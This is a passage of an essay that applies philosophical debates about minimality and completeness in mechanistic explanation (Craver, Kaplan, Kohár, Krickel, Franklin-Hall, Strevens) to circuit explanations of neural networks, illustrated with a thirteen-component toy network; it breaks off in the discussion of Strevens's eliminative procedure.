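# Minimality and Completeness in Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks

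## What a circuit explanation is and why weak components pose a problem

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers experiment on the parts of a network to try to work out which of them produce a particular behaviour. The usual result is a circuit explanation, which lists the parts responsible for that behaviour and describes what each one does and how they connect. A typical behaviour of a language model depends heavily on a few parts and slightly on many more, so researchers have to decide which parts to include.

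Philosophers of science have argued over the same decision in biology and neuroscience, and much of their vocabulary carries over. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, treat the search for mechanisms in language models as closely related to the search for mechanisms in the brain, since both rely mainly on intervening on parts. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend that researchers study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms, because the structure of interest comes from training rather than from a programmer.

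### Mechanisms and the test for membership

A mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. This is close to the "minimal" definition that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), most of the field has adopted. A mechanism is always for a particular phenomenon, such as a worm backing away when something touches its head, rather than for the worm as a whole. Likewise, a circuit in a language model is always for a behaviour that someone has specified, rather than for the model as a whole. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and how exactly one states it matters a good deal.

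The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished etiological explanations, which explain a phenomenon by its history, from constitutive explanations, which explain it by its internal workings. An etiological explanation of a language model's skill at some task would describe its training data and training procedure. Circuit explanations are constitutive because they describe the parts at work while the model processes a prompt and show how their joint activity makes up the behaviour.

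Only some parts of a system belong to the mechanism for a given behaviour. Philosophers call these parts constitutively relevant to the behaviour. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed an experimental test for constitutive relevance, called mutual manipulability. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) restates the conditions. A component X is relevant to what a system S does if X is part of S, some change to X's activity changes what S does, and some change to what S does changes X's activity.

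Their running example is the roundworm *C. elegans* and its touch-sensitive neuron ALML. An experimenter can inhibit the neuron, tap the worm's head, and see whether the worm still reverses, or stimulate the neuron directly and see whether the worm reverses without a tap. Both experiments manipulate a part and observe the behavior of the whole. An experimenter can also work in the other direction, tapping the head and recording whether the neuron fires as the worm backs up.

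Testing in each direction catches errors that testing in the other misses. Blood flow in the brain rises when a person does a mental task, so changing the whole changes the blood flow, but few neuroscientists would list it among the parts that do the thinking. Cutting a computer's power stops a language model from answering, but the power supply does not vary with the user's question.

The test ran into trouble over the idea of manipulating a whole. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can intervene on a whole without at the same time intervening on some of its parts, because the whole is made of them. The clean, one-variable intervention that Craver's wording seemed to require is then impossible. Craver and his co-authors responded by redescribing the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output. To manipulate the whole, on this reading,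 is just to set the input. Their revised test asks for four things:

- inhibiting the component while the input is present alters the output;
- stimulating the component produces the output;
- supplying the input changes the component's activity while the output occurs;
- the activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all of these experiments.

A component that passes the test lies causally between input and output. The revision suits neural networks rather well, since a researcher working at the level of the whole model can set the prompt and read the output scores.

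The revised test is still disputed. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that it can show that something belongs to a mechanism but never that something doesn't. Craver and colleagues do present the test as only a sufficient condition, because a part that fails it may still belong. For example, humans have two kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood alone. Removing one has no measurable effect unless the system is under strain, yet both kidneys are plainly at work in the mechanism.

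The test's conditions mention some change but set no lower limit on its size, which matters for weak components. Craver's 2007 wording, as quoted by Baumgartner and Casini, also includes a separate criterion under which a part is irrelevant if manipulating it does not affect the whole and manipulating the whole does not affect it. A part with a tiny effect in both directions does not count as irrelevant under this criterion.

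### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

To apply this to a network, researchers need a list of candidate parts, which they get by treating the network as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge connects two components when the output of one feeds into the other. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has 144 attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) and 12 larger blocks of neurons that process each position separately. At this level of detail, the graph has 32,491 edges, according to *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026). In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use single neurons as nodes instead, and find that roughly a hundred of them are enough to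 control whether a model with eight billion parameters makes its verbs agree with their subjects.

A circuit is a subgraph of a neural network, made up of the components and connections that a researcher proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour. Definitions differ on whether it must be minimal. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the graph. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes circuits as the *minimal* subgraphs responsible for a task, so its definition builds in one answer to whether weak components belong in a circuit.

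The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI, in which a model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary".

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 Small, largely by ablation. Ablation means replacing a component's output with a neutral or counterfactual value and seeing what changes. The crudest replacement is zero, but they found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a fixed offset. They instead used average outputs over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar but remove the information about which name occurs twice.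 Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved too much information, since every such sentence repeats a name. Mueller and colleagues mostly replace each ablated component's output with the value it would have had on a specific altered prompt.

Measuring what changes requires a score. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a number, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that this equals the log-odds between the two names, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "Mary" divided by the probability of "John". It is therefore measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a difference of 1 nat makes "Mary" about 2.7 times as probable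 as "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 IOI sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

With a score in hand one can ask how well a circuit does without the rest of the network. Ablate everything outside the circuit, measure the score, and place it on a scale between the fully ablated model and the full one:

F = (score of circuit − score of fully ablated model) / (score of full model − score of fully ablated model)

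This ratio, called faithfulness (F), is 0 when the circuit recovers none of the behaviour and 1, or 100%, when it matches the full model. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the circuit's and the model's scores, but Mueller and colleagues prefer the ratio because its 0 and 1 have a fixed meaning. F can exceed 1 because some heads in GPT-2 Small make the correct name less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out may score higher than the full model.

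The formula does not determine how much faithfulness is enough. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses the smallest circuit found that reached 85% faithfulness. Another team could have chosen 80% or 95% and published a different circuit.

### A network with thirteen components

For example, a toy network chooses between answers A and B. Its margin, the logit difference in favour of A, is the sum of the contributions of thirteen components. Component a contributes 5 nats, b contributes 3, c contributes 1, and d1 to d10 contribute 0.1 each. The full margin of 10 nats is the explanandum. Ablating a component sets it to its value on a neutral prompt, where every component contributes nothing, so ablating all thirteen reduces the margin to 0.

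The smallest circuit that reaches a given level of faithfulness follows by addition.

| Faithfulness demanded | Margin needed | Smallest circuit | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0 | a, b, c | 3 |
| 95% | 9.5 | a, b, c and any five of the d's | 8 |
| 99% | 9.9 | a, b, c and any nine of the d's | 12 |
| 100% | 10.0 | everything | 13 |

The first three components account for 90% of the margin, and recovering the last 10% takes ten more. Elimadi also finds this kind of increase in GPT-2 Small, on a much larger scale. Reaching 95% takes five of the ten d's, which can be chosen in 252 ways, so 252 different circuits tie for smallest, and nothing in the network gives a reason to prefer one over another.

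Real networks are less tidy than this toy network, in which effects simply add up. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, following the philosopher William Wimsatt, distinguishes mechanisms from aggregates, in which the whole is a simple sum of interchangeable parts, as the mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains. By that standard the toy network is barely a mechanism. But the simplification has some basis in real models. Attention heads add their outputs to a shared running total from which the model computes its logits, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that most effects are additive when measured in logits. The toy network also has no redundancy. Because no component can stand in for another, a small effect means a small contribution.

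How small d1's effect looks depends on the score. Ablating d1 lowers the margin from 10 to 9.9, a loss of 1%. It lowers the probability of A (with B as the only alternative) by about five parts in a million, because A was already nearly certain. If d1 had been the only component working, ablating it would have lowered that probability by two and a half percentage points. The logit difference falls by 0.1 nats in both situations, which is a good reason to use it here.

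d1 passes the revised test for exactly the same reasons as a, and so do the other nine. Ablating d1 while the network processes the prompt lowers the margin by 0.1. Ablating everything and then restoring d1 alone raises the margin from 0 to 0.1. Replacing the neutral prompt with the real one raises d1's contribution from 0 to 0.1 and the margin from 0 to 10. The activity is the same in each experiment and covers the same range. This result depends on the explanandum. If the explanandum were only that the network ranks A above B, no single ablation would change it, since the margin is still 5 even without a.

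Every d is therefore constitutively relevant to the margin of 10. Most researchers would drop each one without much thought, but the ten together contribute as much as c, which a 90% circuit has to keep. Do the d's belong in the explanation?

The norm of completeness requires an explanation to include all the detail relevant to the phenomenon it explains. The report takes this norm from the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver. The norm of minimality requires an explanation to leave out anything not needed to explain the phenomenon. Michael Strevens has defended this norm, as have Robert Batterman and Collin Rice with different arguments.

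## Model-to-mechanism mapping and the demand for all relevant detail

Philosophers usually trace the norm of completeness to Kaplan and Craver, who defended two claims. The first is that a model cannot explain how a system works if it describes nothing of the system's inner workings. The second is that, among models that do describe some of those workings, the one with more of the relevant detail explains better. Only the second claim bears on whether d1 to d10 belong in an explanation of the toy network, but critics have often attacked the two as a single view.

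### What the mapping requirement rules out

The minimum comes from Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They were arguing against the idea that an equation can explain what a brain does simply by predicting it. Their model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, 3M for short, has two clauses:

- (a) the model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon;
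- (b) the dependencies that the model posits among those variables, mathematical or otherwise, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

One of their cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of how people coordinate their two hands. Someone who wags both index fingers in parallel, and gradually speeds up, will at some point slip into moving them as mirror images of each other. The model describes this with one variable, φ, the difference in phase between the two fingers:

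dφ/dt = −p sin φ − 2q sin 2φ

Mirror-image movement corresponds to φ = 0 and parallel movement to φ = π. For positive p and q, the mirror pattern is always stable, while the parallel pattern is stable only when q/p is above 1/4. The ratio falls as the fingers speed up, so the model predicts the switch from parallel to mirror-image movement. But φ describes the movement of the fingers, and p and q are numbers that researchers adjust to match it. None of these quantities corresponds to a muscle, a nerve cell or a brain region. The model therefore fails clause (a), so clause (b) has nothing to apply to. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the model describes precisely what the mechanism has to produce but doesn't explain how the mechanism produces it.

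The difference-of-Gaussians model shows how an equation might pass. Many cells early in the visual system fire more when light falls on a small central area and less when it falls on the surrounding ring. The model writes the response to light at distance x from the centre as a narrow bell curve minus a broader one:

R(x) = k₁ exp(−x²/r₁²) − k₂ exp(−x²/r₂²), with r₂ larger than r₁

As a curve fitted to recordings, this equation explains no more than the one for the fingers. But its two terms can be read physically, with one set of cells supplying excitation and another, with a wider reach, supplying inhibition. To the extent that anatomists can find such cells and show that they combine in roughly this way, the equation starts to meet 3M's standard for explanation, which depends on what the symbols stand for.

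Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that the mapping requirement covers only constitutive explanations, which explain how a system does what it does. This makes it weaker than its critics tend to assume. The ideal gas law, for example, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing molecules. If someone heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the law helps explain the popping, because the rise in temperature caused it. But the law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, since that is roughly what it states. James Woodward and Michael Rescorla had objected that mechanists must dismiss such laws altogether, along with Bayesian models of perception. Siegel and Craver reply that mechanists dismiss them only as constitutive explanations.

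They also deny that 3M requires all the details or implies that more details make a model better. A model has to reveal only some detail about the mechanism. Woodward's own example, a network model of how people recall a whole memory from a fragment, leaves out most of the biology. Siegel and Craver count it as a genuine constitutive explanation, however incomplete, if it gets the organisation of the real mechanism right.

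For the toy network, 3M excludes a table that lists the margin for every possible prompt, even if every entry is correct. A model that adds up the contributions of a, b and c passes, and so does one that adds up all thirteen. Even a model that includes only a seems to pass as a partial explanation, although it accounts for just half of the margin. So 3M gives no reason either to include the d's or to leave them out.

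### The Hodgkin-Huxley model and the idea of a sketch

The demand for more than this goes back to Craver's treatment of a famous piece of physiology. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre, based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid. Their equation adds up the currents across the fibre's membrane:

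I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

The terms stand for the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak. Each G is a maximum conductance, and n, m and h, which change with voltage and time, determine how much of it is available at any moment. One can derive the pulse's shape, speed and threshold from this equation, as well as the period afterwards when the fibre is hard to excite again. Hodgkin and Huxley won a Nobel Prize for it.

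Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that the equations nevertheless do not explain the action potential, because Hodgkin and Huxley chose the variables n, m and h, and the powers to which they raised them, to fit the data. For sodium they could have used a single variable but found two easier to work with. They pictured three particles that must move into place and a fourth that must stay out of the way before sodium can pass, so that m³h is the probability of all this happening at once. But they wrote that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture, and that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted equally well.

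No one knew what opened and closed the membrane until Bertil Hille and others worked out the structure of ion channels, proteins that let particular ions through. Hille recalled that at the Biophysical Society's meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would stand up and ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word implied nothing about mechanism.

Craver does grant that the equations have explanatory weight when combined with what Hodgkin and Huxley already knew about membranes and ions. He calls this combination a mechanism sketch, a model that describes some of a mechanism's parts, activities or organisation but leaves gaps. Some gaps are obvious, like a question mark in a diagram. Others are obscured by what he calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" or "represent", which name a job without specifying how it is done. These terms are harmless as reminders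 of work still to do, but they become a problem once people forget that they are provisional.

Circuit explanations can be sketchy in the same way, and listing more components does not fix this. A diagram of the toy network could include all thirteen components without explaining how a produces its 5 nats. Conversely, the three-component circuit could describe every multiplication in a, b and c but omit the d's. The argument over weak components is about omitted components like the d's, whereas Craver's complaint about Hodgkin and Huxley was mostly about unexplained parts.

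Craver places the ideally complete description at the opposite end from the sketch. It includes every entity, property, activity and organisational feature relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. He understands the phenomenon broadly, so a full characterisation of the action potential covers the conditions that prevent or alter it, and how the fibre behaves under laboratory manipulations that would never occur in a living squid. If the toy network's phenomenon likewise includes what happens to the margin under each possible ablation, d1 is relevant, because leaving it out leads to a wrong prediction about one of those ablations.

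Craver did not expect anyone to write such a description. He says it would be too unwieldy for prediction and control, and would not illuminate anything for human readers because their memories are limited. Working scientists aim for pragmatic completeness, meaning enough detail to satisfy whoever asked the question. He also places schemata between sketches and complete descriptions. How much detail a schema leaves out depends on its use.

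Critics have nonetheless read him as setting a standard by which every omission counts against a model. Ross and Woodward (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, sum up the view as "the more relevant detail the better". They list Batterman and Rice, Arnon Levy, Mazviita Chirimuuta and Ross herself among those who think that omitting detail can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm. (Ross and Chirimuuta have positive cases of their own, in which the explanation lies in showing that the details do not matter.)

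Levy objected more specifically that calling the Hodgkin-Huxley model a sketch implies it is unfinished. He thought mechanists had no category for a model that explains more because its makers deliberately left out structural detail. Craver's schemata only partly answer this objection, because they allow deliberate abstraction to suit the user, whereas Levy claimed it can improve the explanation itself.

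Some versions of the charge drop the word "relevant", which makes the view much easier to attack. Kaplan may have invited this. Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, finds the phrase "the more detail, the better" in a 2011 paper of Kaplan's, but adds that Kaplan did not mean causally irrelevant detail. Craver has also rejected the unqualified slogan, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, which then raise the question of what to make of an ideal that perhaps nobody should realise.

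The question has some force against Craver in particular, because he defends explanatory models as useful for controlling a system and predicting how it would behave if things were different. If that is the point of explaining, it is odd that the ideal explanation would be too unwieldy to use. His best answer is probably his comparison with what the philosopher Peter Railton called an ideal explanatory text. Such a text contains everything relevant to the phenomenon, but nobody needs to read all of it, and a good short answer draws from it the part that someone needs. On that reading, the ideal determines which details are relevant, but not how many of them to write down.

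### Relevance to a contrast

Craver and Kaplan addressed the charge in 2020. They rejected "more details are better" but accepted "more *relevant* details are better", so they had to say what makes a detail relevant. They proposed stating the explanandum as a contrast, asking why P happened rather than some alternative, P*.

Kohár (2018), in *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts*, quotes their two central definitions. The Salmon-complete mechanism for P rather than P*, which they named after Wesley Salmon, is the set of all and only the factors constitutively relevant to that contrast. Other things being equal, one model has more explanatory force than another if it contains more explanatorily relevant details about that set.

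The words "all and only" mean that the Salmon-complete mechanism excludes any detail that makes no difference between P and P*, even if the detail is true and concerns a part that matters to some other contrast. We return later to whether a completeness norm with this exclusion still differs from Strevens's.

The toy network shows how much depends on the contrast. Suppose that each component can be in only two states, working normally or ablated.

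| Contrast | Smallest ablation that produces the alternative | Relevant components |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rather than 0 | all thirteen components | a, b, c and the ten d's |
| 10 rather than 2 or less | a and b | a and b |
| 10 rather than 9.9 | any one of the d's | the ten d's |

An explanation of why the margin is 10 rather than 0 must include every component, because any one component left working would keep the margin above 0. An explanation of why the margin is 10 rather than 2 or less needs only a and b. The margin cannot exceed 2 when both are ablated, and it cannot fall below 3 while either still works. The d's are constitutively relevant to the margin of 10 but irrelevant to this second question, so an explanation that cites only a and b answers it completely.

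When explaining why the margin is 10 rather than 9.9, the usual ranking of components is reversed. Component a supplies half of the margin, but ablating it lowers the margin to 5, not 9.9. Only losing exactly one d gives 9.9, so the weak components alone explain this contrast.

That last result depends on the two-state assumption. If a could also be reduced slightly, from 5 nats to 4.9, that would be another way of getting 9.9, and a would be relevant. A contrast therefore determines relevance only once the researcher specifies which alternative states of the components count. In circuit research, researchers do this through the ablation method, by choosing the replacement value against which a component's contribution is measured.

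Faithfulness places a circuit's score on a scale from the fully ablated model's score to the full model's, so anyone who uses it to judge a circuit is in effect asking why the margin is 10 rather than 0. Relative to that contrast, the 90% circuit of a, b and c omits ten relevant details, and by Craver and Kaplan's principle, adding any one of them would improve the explanation.

Researchers have reason to stop at three components, since a smaller circuit is easier to remember, check and compare with circuits in other models. Craver and Kaplan accept that abstraction has such benefits but class them as non-explanatory virtues. On their view, it may be sensible to publish the three-component circuit, but that circuit has less explanatory force than a more complete one would.

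Their principle doesn't measure how much force a model has, though. It works well when one model contains everything in another and something more, so a model that includes a, b, c and d1 is better than one that includes only a, b and c. The trouble comes with models that do not overlap. A model that includes only d1, d2 and d3 has more relevant details than a model that includes only a, but the three d's account for 0.3 nats and a accounts for 5. The model with the d's is clearly not the better explanation of why the margin is 10 rather than 0. The obvious repair is to weight details by the size of their effects, which the definition as Kohár quotes it does not do.

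### One mechanism or one for every contrast

In 2021, Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel accepted Craver and Kaplan's appeal to contrasts but objected to building contrasts into mechanisms themselves. If a mechanism is always the mechanism for P rather than P*, then contrasts are part of the world and not just of people's questions about it. Kohár and Krickel found three problems with this view.

The odd ontology problem is that things in the world would have to be contrastive. A car can travel at 90 km/h, but it is much less clear that its travelling at 90 rather than 80 is a further thing in the world.

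This leads to the multiplication of mechanisms problem, which Kohár had illustrated with the car in 2018. There would be one mechanism for its travelling at 90 km/h rather than 88, another for 90 rather than 80, another for 90 rather than standing still, and so on without end, and some of these mechanisms would consist of exactly the same parts. Even the toy network, with every component either on or off, can produce 82 margins other than 10, so it would contain 82 mechanisms for its margin of 10.

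They call the remaining difficulty the ontic completeness problem. Craver holds that the mechanism itself is the explanation, whether or not anyone has described it. But a mechanism cannot leave out any part of itself, so it is hard to see how completeness, which looks like a standard for descriptions, could apply to it.

In Kohár's version, their remedy keeps the contrasts but confines them to explanatory texts, which answer particular why-questions. Each broadly specified phenomenon has one mechanism, which can be described more or less completely, and explanatory texts draw on these descriptions. A request for explanation pairs the actual phenomenon with a class of alternatives. The answer identifies some of the mechanism's components and what would have had to replace them for one of the alternatives to occur.

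This fits circuit research better than the original proposal did. The toy network has one mechanism with thirteen components, and the table above gives three different answers that someone could take from it. Two teams who publish circuits of different sizes for the same behaviour therefore do not necessarily disagree about the network, since they may have answered different questions without saying so.

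Moving the contrasts still leaves the problem of working out what is relevant to one. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*, set out Kohár and Krickel's procedure with the example of a neuron whose action potential always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher:

1. Identify the mechanism that produces the actual peak.
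2. Identify the mechanisms that would produce peaks above 30 millivolts.
3. Among these, find the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between the two, and keep those that all the mechanisms from step 2 share.

They present this as an ideal and admit that real research is messier. The toy network is small enough that we can carry it out exactly. Of the ways to ablate the network, 2,048 leave a margin of 2 or less, and all of them ablate both a and b. The most similar one changes nothing else, so the answer is again a and b.

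For "10 rather than 9.9", ten ablated networks have the required margin of 9.9. Each is missing a different d, and all are equally similar to the actual network. No single d is missing from all of them, but each has nine of the ten d's working, so the explanation becomes "because all ten are working rather than nine". Krickel and colleagues expect such results, since they allow the differences in step 4 to be abstract. An explanation can therefore meet a standard meant to secure completeness without naming any of the weak components.

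Step 3 needs a measure of similarity, and Kohár and Krickel use edit distance, which comes from computer science. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-letter additions, removals or substitutions that turns one into the other. Turning "dogged" into "froggy" takes four. Similarly, the distance between two mechanisms is the number of parts that have to change to turn one into the other, and it is 0 only if the two have the same constituents.

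The same count is a misleading measure of how complete a circuit is in the toy network. A circuit with every component except a is one edit away from the full mechanism but has a faithfulness of 50%, while the circuit of a, b and c is ten edits away and has a faithfulness of 90%. Counting parts gives d the same weight as a, so a useful measure of completeness for circuits would also have to take effect sizes into account.

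### Which parts, and how far down

All of this takes the list of components for granted. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists are not entitled to one, because their account lacks the constraints it would need to separate good explanations from bad. She considers a neuron that releases neurotransmitter at one end when exposed to neurotransmitter at the other. The textbook explanation describes receptors, ion channels and a wave of voltage change running along the cell. She then constructs three bad explanations that also describe organised parts changing in regular ways:

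- one runs through a side effect, a slight vibration of the membrane that always follows exposure but has no influence on the release;
- one divides the neuron into four quarters and says that each changes the state of the next;
- one describes the whole process atom by atom.

Mechanists can rule out the vibration by adopting Woodward's theory of causation, as Craver does. Franklin-Hall accepts this, but notes that Woodward's theory, rather than the account of mechanisms, then excludes the vibration. The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. Craver requires real components to be detectable by several independent methods, open to manipulation, present under normal conditions and stable in their properties. Franklin-Hall argues that a quarter of a neuron can meet each of these criteria. It also meets the mutual manipulability criterion, since stimulating one quarter can make the neuron release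 its transmitter, and exposing the neuron changes the state of every quarter. Mechanists could reply that the right parts are the ones scientists use. Franklin-Hall answers that philosophers would then only be reporting what scientists do, without explaining why some divisions are better than others.

The charge matters for weak components because the division into parts affects which components are weak. If someone groups d1 to d10 into one component, D, then D contributes 1 nat, as much as c. The network then has four components, and none of them is weak. The circuit of a, b and c omits ten relevant details under the old division and one under the new. A demand for all relevant detail does not determine which count is correct.

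Contrasts don't answer her here, because they select among parts that someone has already identified. Neural networks are built from separate attention heads and blocks of neurons, so researchers start with a list of parts, which is a partial answer. But a network contains such units at more than one scale. Arora and colleagues treated single neurons as components where others had used larger units, and a component that looks strong at one scale may consist of many weak ones at another.

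Her atom-by-atom explanation raises a further difficulty. Mechanists reject black boxes because explaining a system means looking at its parts. If looking at the parts improves an explanation, it seems that looking inside those parts should improve it further, and so on down to physics. Franklin-Hall calls this the stop problem. Kohár and Krickel discuss much the same worry as the "vertical" form of "more details are better". In their example, the activity of the hippocampus is clearly relevant to spatial memory but the interactions of quarks are clearly not, so details must stop being relevant at some level in between.

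A contrast does help with this, because it gives a reason to look inside a component only if its internals differ between the actual mechanism and the alternative. In explaining why the margin is 10 rather than 2 or less, there is no reason to look inside c, which works the same way in the most similar alternative. There may be a reason to look inside a and b, but even there the explanation can leave out lower-level details that Woodward calls conditionally irrelevant. A detail is conditionally irrelevant if, once the higher-level variables are fixed, changing it makes no further difference to the outcome. If a contributes 5 nats, it does not matter to the margin which of its internal sums produced them, or which chip did the arithmetic.

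Kohár and Krickel note that Woodward compares whole explanations given at different levels, whereas they want to know how many levels a single explanation should span. His test still seems useful for their purpose because it gives a reason, independent of the reader's patience, to stop adding detail. Franklin-Hall said mechanists lacked such a reason. However, the test does not determine which higher-level variables to start from, so it does not rule out quarter-neurons.

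### Abstraction inside a complete explanation

Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini went further in 2016 and denied that completeness and abstraction compete. They argued that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation abstracts, because the phenomenon it explains is usually general. For example, neurons that produce action potentials differ in many small ways. An explanation of how neurons in general produce action potentials has to identify the components and causal powers they share and leave out the peculiarities of individual cells. This kind of abstraction does more than make the explanation easier to follow, because it identifies what is responsible for the general phenomenon.

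Krickel and colleagues give an example from research on Alzheimer's disease. In 2017, Yu and colleagues modelled patients' brains as networks of 90 regions, with connections in five bands of brain-wave frequency. In patients with worse cognitive scores, the hubs, which are the regions normally best connected across all the bands, had lost more of their connections. Damage to the hubs is therefore the proposed explanation of why some patients have cognitive deficits and others do not, though the evidence so far is only correlational. Krickel and colleagues argue that if this explanation is right, a list of every lost connection in every patient would add nothing to it, because the affected patients share the damage to hubs but differ in which connections they have lost.

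They see a tension between such explanations and 3M, which they take to require that a model's variables map onto working parts. "Damage to hubs" instead describes a pattern across the whole network. The tension looks milder under Kaplan and Craver's own wording, since clause (a) also allows variables to correspond to organisational features.

For circuits, the scope of the explanandum therefore matters as much as its contrast. If the explanandum is the margin of one network on one prompt, d1 to d10 are facts about that network and may well belong in the explanation. But suppose the explanandum is how networks of this kind come to prefer A, and another network trained in the same way has a, b and c but different small contributions. Naming d1 to d10 would then describe only the first network, just as a list of one patient's lost connections describes only that patient.

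Miłkowski reaches a similar position by comparing two brain simulations. Henry Markram's Blue Brain project simulated part of the somatosensory cortex of a 14-day-old rat in more biological detail than anyone had attempted before. Spaun, from Chris Eliasmith's laboratory, used 2.5 million much simpler neurons and left out the molecular detail, but it could perform eight tasks. If completeness meant as much detail as possible, Blue Brain would be the better explanation and Spaun only a sketch.

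Miłkowski thinks the comparison makes no sense until someone says what each simulation is meant to explain. Spaun has definite explananda in its eight tasks. A simulation without an explanandum is hard to test, because there is nothing in particular to compare its behaviour with. A simulation can also run without trouble and still be incomplete. Programmers routinely add parts with no evidence behind them to get the software working, and these are hard to distinguish afterwards from the parts that represent the brain.

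Miłkowski disagrees with Kaplan about why models leave things out. As Miłkowski reads them, Kaplan and other mechanists tolerate idealisation for practical reasons, such as limited computing power. Miłkowski holds that sufficiently complex systems require it in principle. A model as complicated as the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain, which is known as Bonini's paradox. The idealisations he defends include combining several factors into one causal variable. He maintains that a model that does this can still meet the norm of completeness, provided it represents all and only the factors relevant to its phenomenon.

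The argument from Bonini's paradox is weaker than the one from relevance. People's inability to understand a model as complicated as the brain is a human limitation, so Craver and Kaplan could count ease of understanding among the non-explanatory virtues of brevity. The argument from relevance is harder for them to answer, because they never asked for details that make no difference to the explanandum.

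The point is clearer for artificial networks than for brains. Neuroscientists don't have a complete wiring diagram of a human brain with the strength of every connection, but anyone can download the equivalent for GPT-2 Small. The file omits nothing about how the model computes its outputs, and its variables map onto the network's parts as exactly as 3M could require. If more detail of any kind made an explanation better, interpretability researchers would have had nothing left to explain about GPT-2 Small once OpenAI released it.

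## Strevens's kairetic account: keeping only what makes a difference

Craver and Kaplan ask for every relevant detail and use contrasts to decide which details are relevant. Michael Strevens builds his theory of explanation around a different test of relevance. In *Depth* (Strevens 2011), a short summary of his 2008 book of the same name, he calls the theory the kairetic account, after *kairos*, the Greek word for a decisive point. On this account, a good explanation is the least detailed causal story that still guarantees the event being explained, or at least makes it very likely.

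### Whether an event occurs and how it occurs

Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window and the window shatters. The way the glass breaks depends on the rock's mass and speed and, very slightly, on the temperature of the room and the gravitational pull of a passing lorry. An explanation of why each splinter landed where it did would need all of these details, but an explanation of why the window shattered can leave out the lorry, because the window would have shattered without it. Strevens keeps only the details that make a difference to whether an event occurs and drops those that affect only how it occurs.

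His account starts from causal influence, which he takes from fundamental physics. He is neutral about what influence is, because he thinks several philosophical theories of it would work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sees this neutrality as a strength, since it lets us study explanation without first settling on a theory of causation. But influence is too common to explain much by itself, since even the lorry has some. Strevens therefore adds a test that selects the influences that made a difference. On his view, an ordinary causal claim such as "aspirin causes headache relief" is already a claim about which influences pass this test.

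In the toy network, d1 has some influence on the margin, which is enough to pass Craver's test for constitutive relevance. Strevens would also ask which fact about the margin we want to explain and whether d1 makes a difference to that fact.

### Deleting premises and weakening them

Strevens's test applies to causal models. A causal model is a set of true statements from which it follows that the event occurs, by a derivation that tracks the causal process. In *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, Weatherson describes the derivation as a chain of simple steps, each of which infers E from C and "if C then E", where C really did cause E. The premises usually include some initial conditions, a law or two, and an assumption that nothing interferes. The causal requirement rules out derivations that run from effect to cause, such as deducing the speed of the rock from the damage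 to the glass.

A causal model of the shattering might start with these premises:

- Suzy's rock weighs 500 grams and hits the window at 15 metres per second;
- the rock is red;
- any rock over 100 grams that hits this window at more than 5 metres per second shatters it;
- nothing gets in the way.

The eliminative procedure deletes a premise and checks whether the rest still entail the event. It removes the premise about the rock's colour but has to keep the one about its mass and speed, because the event doesn't follow without it. That premise is still more precise than the derivation needs, since any mass over 100 grams would have been enough.

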